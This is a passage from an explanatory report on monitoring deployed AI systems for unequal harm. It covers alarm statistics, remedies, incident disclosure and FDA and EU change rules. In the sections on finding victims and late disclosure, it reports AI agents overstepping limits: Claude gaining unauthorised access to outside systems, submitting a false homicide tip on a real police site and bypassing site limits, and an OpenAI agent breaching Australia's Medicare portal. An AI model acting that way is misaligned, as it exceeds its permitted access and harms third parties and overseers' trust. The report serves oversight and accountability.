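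A window may contain few people, so when the measured gap leaves the allowed range, the cause is often chance. The tool resamples the window's data many times to estimate a confidence interval, and raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the range. With a limit of 10 points and a margin of error of 5.8, the measured gap has to exceed 15.8 points to raise an alert. If the true gap is 8 points, which is allowed, alerts based on the measured gap alone would go off in about a quarter of windows, and alerts based on the interval in fewer than 1 in 200.

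The drawback is a slow response to moderate problems. If the true gap grows to 12 points, the interval will lie outside the range in only about one window in ten. Because each window is tested separately, nine consecutive windows with measured gaps of 11 to 15 points raise no alert, although together they are strong evidence of a problem.

Narrower limits would catch more disparities but also raise more false alarms, which add up because a monitor runs many checks. A monitor that tests every two days with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time will produce about nine false alarms a year for each gap it tracks. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) ran a window monitor on ten successive batches of 1,000 people from a US income dataset. The confidence intervals for the gap were 6.7 to 10.9 points wide, and only some batches raised an alert. The paper interprets the alerts as a response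 to genuine variation, but chance is at least as good an explanation, because all the batches came from one fixed dataset with no known change in it.

### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one window to the next. Factories have used it since the 1950s to detect machines that are drifting out of adjustment. The team sets a target gap, which is the usual gap when nothing is wrong, and an allowance for small departures from it. After each window, it calculates

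new sum = max(0, old sum + observed gap − target gap − allowance).

Small gaps lower the sum, but never below zero, so a good year can't offset large gaps later. The alarm goes off when the sum passes a fixed threshold. Suppose the target is 2 points, the allowance is 1 and the threshold is 3.

| Window | Observed gap | Gap minus target and allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
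| 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The third window triggers the alarm, although none of the three gaps would set off a monitor with a 10-point limit. A steady gap of 3.5 points would trigger it in the seventh window.

The threshold has to suit the noise in the data. With only 200 and 2,000 cases per window, chance alone would push the sum above 3 about once every eight windows, even if the true gap stayed at 2 points. A threshold of 11 would reduce false alarms to about one in 100 windows. If the true gap then rose to 7 points, the alarm would typically take three or four windows to go off.

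Roy and colleagues measured this trade-off on simulated patients with 16 diseases. They generated three patient populations for each disease, which gave 48 runs of 40 windows with 1,200 patients each. Halfway through each run, they made the model worse for patients who had public insurance or no insurance. The CUSUM tracked the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. They set its threshold at four, six or eight times the standard deviation of that gap before the change.

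| Threshold (standard deviations) | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

At the middle threshold, the system scored about 3,000 patients between the change and the alarm. The averages leave out changes the monitor missed, so they make the strictest setting look better than it is.

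At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. That set had the noisiest gaps before the change, so the rule gave it the highest threshold even though the change was hardest to see there. A hospital that copies another hospital's threshold may get constant false alarms, or no alarm when a disparity grows. It should instead decide how many false alarms it can tolerate and set the threshold from its own data. The patients were invented, so the delays in the table don't show what a real hospital should expect, but the warning about copied thresholds probably still applies because real hospitals also differ in how noisy their data are.

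Other experiments produced quicker alarms under easier conditions. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) fed a model 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms. From the 101st batch, they greatly increased the share of images from Pacific Islander patients and patients aged 80 or over, two groups in which the model missed more cancers. As in the earlier hospital example, the mix of patients changed while the model stayed the same. A CUSUM on the model's overall true-positive rate detected the change quickly, with only a few false alarms. But the dataset contained only 67 positive images from Pacific Islander patients, so the batches must have reused them many times. Real batches would contain new patients and vary more.

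Narla tested a CUSUM monitor on 21 models whose decision thresholds had been adjusted to equalise the groups' rates of positive predictions. The monitor added up the amounts by which the gap between groups exceeded 11 points. It flagged nine models within two steps because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. Another five met that limit at first, and the monitor flagged them seven or eight steps after Narla began to undo the correction. It never flagged the other seven. In one of those, the gap grew from 1 point to nearly 13, but the excess did not add up to enough to trigger a flag before the simulation ended. A team that sets a generous limit can expect such misses.

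### Tests that allow constant checking

A CUSUM that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm. That is acceptable for an internal warning but awkward for an auditor who intends to accuse a company of discrimination. Ordinary significance tests don't solve the problem, because anyone who repeats a test every week until the result is significant will eventually get such a result by chance. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which repeated tests without correction sometimes raised false alarms in more than half of the trials, although the intended limit was 10% or less.

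Their alternative imagines a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. The sceptic starts with 1 unit of money. In the hospital, each round uses one patient from each group who really has the disease. A result is 1 if the system found the case and 0 if it missed it. Before seeing the results, the sceptic chooses a stake between −½ and ½, which is positive for a bet that the system favours group A. Then

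new wealth = old wealth × [1 + stake × (result in A − result in B)].

With a stake of 0.2, wealth rises to 1.2 if the system finds the case in A and misses the one in B. It stays at 1.2 if the next two results match. If the system then misses the case in A and finds the one in B, wealth falls to 0.96.

If the true-positive rates are equal, no betting strategy makes money on average. A theorem by Jean Ville then implies that the chance of wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore check the results after every patient and declare the system unfair as soon as wealth reaches 20, with an overall false-alarm risk of at most 5%. For a 1% risk, the threshold is 100.

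If the system is unfair, wealth tends to grow exponentially. The method sets each stake from past results, so the stakes rise when one group keeps winning. With true-positive rates of 74% and 65%, even a sceptic who knew the best stake from the start would need about 310 pairs of patients on average to detect the gap. The number of pairs needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so a gap half as large takes at least four times as long to detect.

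The auditor can also ignore gaps that are too small to matter. To do this, the auditor subtracts the tolerated gap from the difference in results and runs two games, one for each direction, with an alarm when either reaches 40. If staff check some kinds of patient more often than others, the auditor can weight the results to correct for this, though it makes the test slower. An auditor who compares 20 pairs of groups can keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% by raising each threshold from 20 to 400.

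Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and insurance data. It almost always detected unfairness sooner than ordinary tests with the same rate of false alarms. In one experiment they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test stayed within its limit on false alarms, while ordinary tests corrected for repeated testing sometimes exceeded theirs. The betting test is not guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and later closes, though it usually will if the gap lasts long enough.

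A hospital has good reason to run a CUSUM for early warning and a betting test for conclusions that others may challenge. A company may show an outside auditor only its system's decisions. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tests that query a system one case at a time and stop once there is enough evidence. Access to scores as well as decisions gives the auditor more information, but a test based on scores does not measure exactly the same gap as one based on decisions. The auditor in this study drew cases from a fixed pool, so the tests can detect a change in the model but not in the people it serves.

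### Monitors that update after every decision

Computer scientists have approached the same problem through runtime verification, which checks software while it runs. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that treat a decision system as a black box. After each event, such as a loan application or a decision, the monitor gives a range for the true gap and a level of confidence. The range narrows as data accumulate. In tests on a simulated bank and college, each update took less than a millisecond, which is fast enough to monitor every decision.

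The monitors come with two kinds of guarantee. A pointwise guarantee of 95% means that the range has a 95% probability of containing the true value at any one moment, so over a long run it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. A uniform guarantee of 95% means that there is a 95% probability that the range contains the true value at every moment. This requires wider ranges, but anyone who plans to act on the first bad reading needs it. The mathematics is closely related to that of the betting test.

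These guarantees require the sequence of events to form a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. The probabilities may be unknown, but they must not change. If the monitor can observe only part of the state, such as an applicant's group but not the credit score, the process must also have settled into a steady pattern, and someone must supply an upper limit on how long the starting point noticeably affects later events.

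The requirement that probabilities stay fixed is a serious limitation. Suppose a bank treats two groups equally for 10,000 decisions each and then develops a 10-point gap. After another 1,000 decisions for each group, the average gap since launch is only 0.9 points. The bank needs a CUSUM or a window of recent decisions to detect the change.

Any monitor that predicts the future has to make some assumptions. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) prove this with coins in *Algorithmic Fairness: A Runtime Perspective*. One process always uses a coin that lands tails. Another uses the same coin until some unknown day, then switches to one that always lands heads. Before that day, the two processes produce identical records, so an observer can't tell from the records whether the switch will happen. Measuring the past is much easier, since a monitor can track the exact share of heads so far by storing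 a running average and a count. A bank can therefore always report the gap between groups in its past approvals, but any claim that the gap will stay small depends on what the bank assumes about the future.

Tools for such monitoring are becoming easier to use. *FairMon* (2026) lets a user write a fairness rule in a specialised language and track the relevant rates on line plots. It uses COMPAS as its example.

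### Complaints and incident reports

The alarms described so far detect only gaps that someone has chosen to measure. People who use a system, or who are subject to its decisions, can report harms that nobody thought of. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the software that automatically cropped photographs seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter had tested the software before launch and found no evidence of bias. After the complaints it tested again, and in 2021 it reported that the software favoured white people over Black people by 4% and women over men by 8%. The company largely stopped cropping photographs automatically.

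A complaint can also be wrong about the cause. In 2019, several customers complained that the Apple Card gave women much lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator investigated and concluded in 2021 that the bank behind the card had not broken fair lending law, though it criticised the poor explanations customers had received. The complaints were still useful because they led to an analysis the public would not otherwise have seen.

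The number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, and a lack of complaints from a group is no evidence that the system treats it well. Suppose a system harms 50 of 1,000 people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B. If 10% of those harmed in A complain and 2% in B do, the organisation receives five complaints from A and two from B, although the system harmed twice as many people in B. People are less likely to complain if they don't speak the organisation's language, fear the authorities or don't know that a system assessed them. A patient whose disease the system missed may never learn of the error.

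Complaints are most useful as a guide to what to measure next. For each one, the organisation should record the date, the system version, the input and the output, so that it can reproduce the case and look for similar ones. A nurse might report that the system failed to flag two patients whose notes came through an interpreter. The hospital can then draw a random sample of interpreted cases, compare their true-positive rate with that for other patients, and add the comparison to its regular monitoring if it finds a gap. Staff often see such patterns before patients do, so they need a quick way to report a single odd case without proving that it is part of a trend.

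### How monitoring a chatbot differs

Many of a chatbot's tasks have no single right answer, so the organisation has to decide what counts as worse treatment before measuring it. It might compare how often the chatbot refuses requests, gives wrong information or gives less detailed advice to each group. It can then use the same alarms on these rates as it would for a classifier.

People usually reveal which group they belong to only by chance, through their language, dialect or a remark about themselves to the chatbot. Monitoring by group may therefore mean reading private conversations and inferring sensitive facts from them. Comparing users by language is often easiest, because the organisation can identify the language without inferring anything else about the person.

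Since nobody can read millions of conversations, companies often use another model to grade them, and the grader may be biased. If it wrongly marks 2% of good answers as unhelpful when the user writes standard English and 6% when the user writes in a dialect, it will report a 4-point gap that does not exist. People who know the dialect should grade a random sample of the same conversations so the company can measure the grader's errors separately for each group.

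Serious failures may also be too rare for sampling to reveal a difference between groups. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 0.1% of conversations in one language and 0.2% in another. Samples of 10,000 conversations in each language would contain about 10 and 20 cases, a difference that could be due to chance. For rare harms, the organisation will learn more from user reports and from searches for particular kinds of conversation.

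A company can test for disparities without reading private conversations. It can send the live product the same 200 matched pairs of requests every day, each pair differing only in a name or dialect, and feed the gap in refusals or quality into a CUSUM. The requests should go through the customers' interface, so that the test also covers changes outside the model. A fault that lasts 16 hours, as Grok's did, could fall entirely between two daily tests, so a product with millions of users needs hourly tests. The company should also vary the wording regularly to make the test harder for the model to recognise.

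## What to do when monitoring finds harm

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that use personal data, points out that monitoring is useless without a plan for reacting to what it finds. The team should write the plan before launch and name someone who can restrict or stop the system without further approval. When monitoring finds signs of harm, that person has to confirm them, limit the damage, find the cause, correct and retest the system, and tell and compensate the people it harmed. If the harm is serious, limiting the damage comes first.

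### Confirming the signal

The team first checks for ordinary explanations, such as a changed record code or outcomes that arrive late for one group. It then measures the gap again on new cases, because measured gaps that set off an alarm tend to be larger than the true gap. Suppose the true gap is 9 points, the margin of error is 5.8 points and the alarm goes off at a measured gap of 10 points or more. The measured gaps that trigger it will average about 12 points.

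Patients may be harmed while the hospital waits for confirmation. Suppose it sees 400 patients from group B a week, of whom 20 have the disease, and the system now finds 65% of those cases instead of 74%. Four weeks of checking would mean about seven more missed diagnoses, which may be tolerable for a slow disease but not for one that kills within days. How easily the hospital could undo a precaution also matters. Asking doctors to look again at group B's patients wastes some time if the alarm was false, so the hospital needs little proof before doing so.

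### Rollback, restriction, human review or shutdown

Rollback is usually the quickest remedy when a recent update caused the harm, as when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in about a day. It fails if the old version was biased too, or if the population has changed since that version was last in use. Suppose an update finds 70% of the real cases in group B. The old version found 74% at launch, but it would find only 65% among today's patients because the second form of the disease has since spread. The hospital can discover this only by running the old version on current cases. If it never updated its model, it has no earlier version to restore. Rollback also doesn't remove notes that an agent has stored or supply repayment records that a lender never collected.

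The organisation can instead narrow the permitted uses, keeping the system for the people, places or tasks where it still works. To do this, it has to know which those are. A hospital that knows only group B's average may withdraw the system from patients it serves well, or keep it for patients in other groups who have the same form of the disease.

If the team hands cases to people, it needs enough reviewers. At ten minutes each, 400 patients a week would take 67 hours, nearly the full-time work of two doctors. The reviewers should decide before they see the system's score, so that it doesn't sway them. They may also be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were, so the team should compare their decisions across groups too.

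Shutdown is right when the harm is severe and nobody can tell how far it extends, or when the system's benefits don't justify the risk. But the decision depends on what the system does. The hospital's system, at 65%, still finds 13 of group B's 20 cases each week. If doctors alone would find ten, switching it off would mean three more missed diagnoses a week. The case for stopping a system at the first credible warning is much stronger when it selects people for fraud investigation, because stopping it rarely hurts the people it would have selected.

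The textbook chapter advises teams to plan a shutdown by listing every program that uses the system's output. Otherwise, a retired fraud detector, for example, could keep sending customers false alarms through a connection nobody switched off.

### Waymo's freeway pauses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, restricted the use of its system several times in 2026. The concern was collisions rather than bias, but the company's filings describe each step in unusual detail.

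On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco. Waymo had already temporarily restricted freeway driving after six similar events in Phoenix in April. According to its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a company safety committee restricted it again on 19 May until the company could find and address the causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise construction zones, and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, which it began on 16 June. It started to return to freeways on 25 June, but returned to those in the Bay Area later, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

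The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). It kept its city-street service and continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Before it lifts the ban, the department wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

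Waymo then filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished that update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent remedy, so Waymo kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

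The restriction protected road workers and kept most of the service running, so it was a better choice than a full shutdown or another quick patch. The return in June is harder to defend in hindsight. Another Waymo fix is also in doubt. In December 2025 the company recalled cars that, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), stopped for school buses but then drove on too early. The regulator is now investigating whether the recall's update failed, since most of the violations came after it.

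### Finding the cause and everyone affected

While the restriction is in force, the team can look for the cause. If the frozen model and the updated one have the same gap on the same cases, the update probably did not cause it, and the team should look at the patients, the inputs and how staff use the advice. Breaking the errors down further, for instance by form of the disease, may show which patients the system fails.

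The team also has to find earlier victims, and its first search may be too narrow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator, it discovered a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incidents as serious.

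Such a search is possible only if the records still exist. Data protection rules push organisations to delete personal data once they retire a system, but the textbook chapter recommends checking first for legal reasons to keep some of it. An unfinished search for victims should be one of those reasons, because a hospital that has deleted last year's scores can't identify the patients it needs to call back.

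### Retraining and separate thresholds

Retraining suits a model trained on outdated examples or on too few examples of some people. The hospital could add recent cases of the second form of the disease. An incremental update, which continues training the existing model on new data, is fast but can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse at what it learned earlier. Full retraining takes longer but can remove biases built up over many small updates. Neither method helps if the model is trained to predict the wrong thing, or if its inputs contain no sign of the second form.

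Adjusting decision thresholds is quicker because it doesn't change the model. The hospital lowers the score at which it flags patients in group B until the system finds 74% of their cases. Suppose this raises the group's false-positive rate from 10% to 14%. Each week the system will find about two more of the 20 patients with the disease and wrongly flag about 15 more of the 380 without it. This is worthwhile if a flag leads to a blood test, but doubtful if it leads to surgery. The model is still no better at recognising the second form.

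Separate thresholds also require the organisation to know each person's group when it makes the decision, and they may be illegal. US law, for example, forbids employers from using different cut-offs for different races or sexes on employment tests.

### When threshold adjustments made matters worse

Narla tested threshold adjustment in eight domains: criminal justice, income prediction, law school admissions, consumer credit, agricultural lending, health care, education and a benchmark collection. Two of the domains used the same law school data, so there were seven separate sources. Narla trained three standard models in each domain and adjusted two or three of them, 21 in all, with Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer. This widely used tool chose thresholds for each group to equalise the rates of positive predictions. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates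 before and after the adjustment.

The adjustment narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 models that started with a gap above 20 points. It widened the gap in three of the four that started below 5 points. The other three models, all from health care, started between 6.9 and 9.2 points, and the gap narrowed in two of them. The table shows one case in which the gap narrowed and five in which it grew.

| Data and type of model | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
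|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 | 71.4 |
| School mathematics, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 |
| Health survey, random forest | 8.9 | 25.3 |
| Agricultural loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Consumer loans, logistic regression | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Most of the failures at large gaps came from the way Narla measured the gaps. Four of the five failures were in the COMPAS and income data, where very small groups again distorted the result. With groups of fewer than 30 people left out, the adjustment narrowed the gap in the COMPAS model above from 38.5 points to 18.7.

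The fifth, the school mathematics model, had a more practical cause, which was that the tool had set its thresholds using the model's training records. A random forest can almost memorise its training records, so thresholds that suit those records may not suit new people. When Narla set the thresholds using records left out of training, the gap fell to 0.7 points in the school data and 3.7 in the health survey. Any team that adjusts thresholds should do the same.

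The evidence that adjusting a nearly fair model makes it less fair is weaker than three increases in the gap might suggest. One increase was a tenth of a point, and the other two came from agricultural loans, where the groups were types of business. Still, a team has little to gain by correcting a gap of 1 point, and the correction may reduce the model's accuracy.

A smaller gap between groups can also hide a worse outcome for everyone. One consumer loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. An adjustment made the rates almost equal by raising predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. A lender that followed these predictions would refuse far more poor applicants than before. Part of the rise may be due to the adjustment tool's settings, which, unlike the original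 model, gave equal weight to accuracy on defaulters and on people who repaid. Narla did not test the effect of that change separately.

The same problem affects the estimates of lost accuracy. In the benchmark data, the gaps fell by 96% to 97% for three models, but accuracy also fell, by 1 point for the random forest and by about 15 or 16 points for the other two.

### Retesting before a restart

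A corrected system needs the same comparison on fresh cases as any other update, and should then return to service in stages. This takes longer when failures are rare. Waymo's eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November averaged about one every five days. To be 95% confident that a new version did better, Waymo would have to run it at the same scale for two weeks without an incident. With a tenth of the freeway driving, that would take 20 weeks. Both periods would be longer in practice, because several cars sometimes made the same mistake at once. Simulations and supervised drives can shorten the wait if they include the conditions that caused the failures.

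### Telling people too late

The organisation should tell the people affected without waiting until the correction is finished. A patient whose disease the system may have missed can then see a doctor sooner, and a rejected applicant can ask someone to review the decision. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents set only the latest acceptable date. In two cases from 2026, the people affected heard about the incident months afterwards, though neither case involved unequal treatment.

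On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form to say it might have information about a case (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). The tip had been marked as spam, but the police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Associated Press, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

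Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal and says the company notified each government agency involved. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This restriction was sensible, but it came after the model had acted on real sites.

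In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Both companies may be right that little harm resulted, but the police and the Australian government could not check this before they knew what had happened. Once they found out, they could at least complain publicly. A job applicant rejected by a biased system would probably never learn of the bias unless the employer disclosed it.

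### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials had warnings for years but did not act on them. Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that pays much of the cost of childcare. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model, trained on past claims, to choose which claims officials should check. It treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials who checked these claims received no explanation of the scores. Parents could also come under suspicion without the model, because fraud teams investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers.

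Small errors could then ruin a family. If parents could not prove that they had paid their own share of the cost, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards parents at one childcare agency and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. That August, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the same affair and also recommended compensation. The authority could have suspended its demands for repayment while it investigated, and collected the money later if the warnings proved false. Because it kept demanding repayment, families lost savings and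 homes.

Official findings came only after journalists and members of parliament had pursued the matter. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that using nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the government, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the next month.

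The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Almost 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 it had recognised more than half of them. Parents who had lost more than €30,000 needed an individual assessment, and many waited years for one. A flat payment gives some people too much and others too little, but it reaches them while it can still prevent an eviction. An organisation that has harmed many people should pay a flat sum first and assess larger losses afterwards. It should bear the burden of proof in those assessments because it holds the records.

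## Approving changes before they are made

Where the law requires an assessment before an AI system is sold, a significant change to the system may require another one. Reviewing every update from scratch would delay improvements for patients, including corrections of bias. But if makers could change an approved system freely, the approval would soon be little guide to the product hospitals were using. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this concern about algorithms that keep learning, since they could diverge from the version the regulator reviewed.

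The number of products makes individual review harder. By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted 1,614 authorisations for AI-enabled medical devices, including about 279 a year since 2023, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. If each device had one significant update a year, the FDA would have to review almost six updates for every authorisation it now grants. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a paper from a surgeons' society, warns that review bottlenecks could delay improvements.

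The US and the EU have chosen similar solutions. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, and the first assessment covers them along with the original system. The maker can then make those changes without a new assessment.

### What a US plan contains

The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave such plans a legal basis in 2022. The FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and the current version (2025) in August 2025. Both versions have the same three parts and similar example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Plans are optional, as FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). They cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application.

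The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends limiting the description to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might plan to retrain its model on new data, support more types of scanner, or improve results for patients on whom it had too little data. The description should also state how often the changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

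The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker sets the pass marks in advance. If a change fails its test and the maker can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and abandon the change. But the maker may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, as Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change*.

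The FDA also wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. This matters because small losses add up. Suppose a plan lets each update lower the true-positive rate for group B by up to 2 percentage points. After five updates, a rate of 74% could fall to 64%, even though each update stayed within the limit. If the same limit applied to the comparison with the original, the rate could not fall below 72%.

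The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the tests in the protocol address those risks. The risks include unintended bias. According to Baumhardt, the FDA added a mention of it to this part after publishing its draft.

A plan can't change what the device is for, and it generally can't extend the device to new conditions or patients. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker sells software that helps doctors assess skin lesions from photographs. Its plan can cover additional smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard, but not heat-sensing cameras or a version that patients use by themselves. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the government can seize.

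The FDA wants makers to tell users that the device has a plan for changes and that updates may change how it performs. After each update, makers should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The FDA also wants the public summary of each device to cover the planned changes, the tests, the pass marks and how users will learn of updates. Makers may leave out trade secrets.

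### How a plan treats subgroups

The FDA wants training and test data to represent the intended patients by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disease severity, including combinations of these. It asks makers which high-risk subgroups they need to evaluate, how they will notice a change in a subgroup's results after release, and how they will tell users about known biases. But the guidance is not binding. It sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't require each group to pass its own test. So a plan that sets a pass mark only for overall performance could allow an update that makes the device worse for a minority, unless the FDA's reviewers object.

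In one of the FDA's example scenarios, a plan can instead help a small group. A maker sells software that recommends ventilator settings, but it had too little data on patients with a particular condition. Its plan is to retrain the model for these patients at individual hospitals, so that the recommended breathing volumes vary less. Following its protocol, the maker collects the data, retrains the model and checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events. The results meet the protocol's criteria, so the maker updates the software at those hospitals and revises the labelling without a new application.

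In a variation on this scenario, the maker attempts the same change but has to test it against a different reference standard, the measure that defines the right answer. The maker needs a new application because the FDA authorised the testing method along with the change.

Even an improvement for a subgroup can fall outside a plan. In another example, retraining makes an ultrasound tool work better for some children, and the maker wants to state this in the labelling. The FDA had already authorised the tool for children, but the plan did not include this change, so the maker has to apply again.

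### Plans in practice

The maker of Fibresolve, a tool that analyses lung scans, has published the results of updating it under a plan. Fibresolve helps doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from similar illnesses. The original version used only the scan, and the update adds age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. If the lung capacity measure is missing, the software uses the original version, so the update can't make those patients' results worse. This avoids the harm that the emergency department's update did to patients without laboratory results.

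*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included the maker's staff, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The true-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and the false-positive rate fell from 13.4% to 12.0%. The plan required evidence that neither rate had worsened by 10 percentage points or more. The gains could be due to chance, but the results made a loss anywhere near 10 points very unlikely.

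The evidence on subgroups was much weaker. The plan required a check that the update was not inferior for subgroups, but the study describes its subgroup results as exploratory. At most 43 of the patients were not White. If they had the disease as often as the other patients, only about 12 of them had it, and one more missed case would lower their true-positive rate by 8 percentage points. The patients' records also dated from 2005 to 2018. Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison fair, but it can't show how well either version works for patients today.

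Few makers have used these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unknown. Part of the reason may be that many of these devices predate the final guidance. Use is growing in radiology, where *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025.

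Outsiders often can't tell what a plan permits. Public documents listed the changes for 90% of the 43 plans, but mentioned an impact assessment, the part that should deal with bias, for only 72%. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database and the summaries didn't match. None of the radiology summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or how much drift would trigger retraining. The makers may monitor performance and set a drift limit without publishing either, but a hospital that relies on the summary can't tell whether they do.

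### The EU's test for a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, before they sell it. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that does at least one of two things:

- It affects whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight.
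- It alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial if the provider determined them and their effects on performance in advance, and recorded both in the technical documentation. For example, a provider might record that monthly retraining may move each group's true-positive rate by up to 2 points. If retraining moved one group's rate by 5 points, that change would not be exempt.

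*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this advance description must be, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model to learn from. A US plan must also be accepted by an FDA reviewer, while the provider of a hiring system in the EU carries out its own conformity assessment without an outside body. Such a provider could write a vague plan and approve it itself, although regulators could challenge it later.

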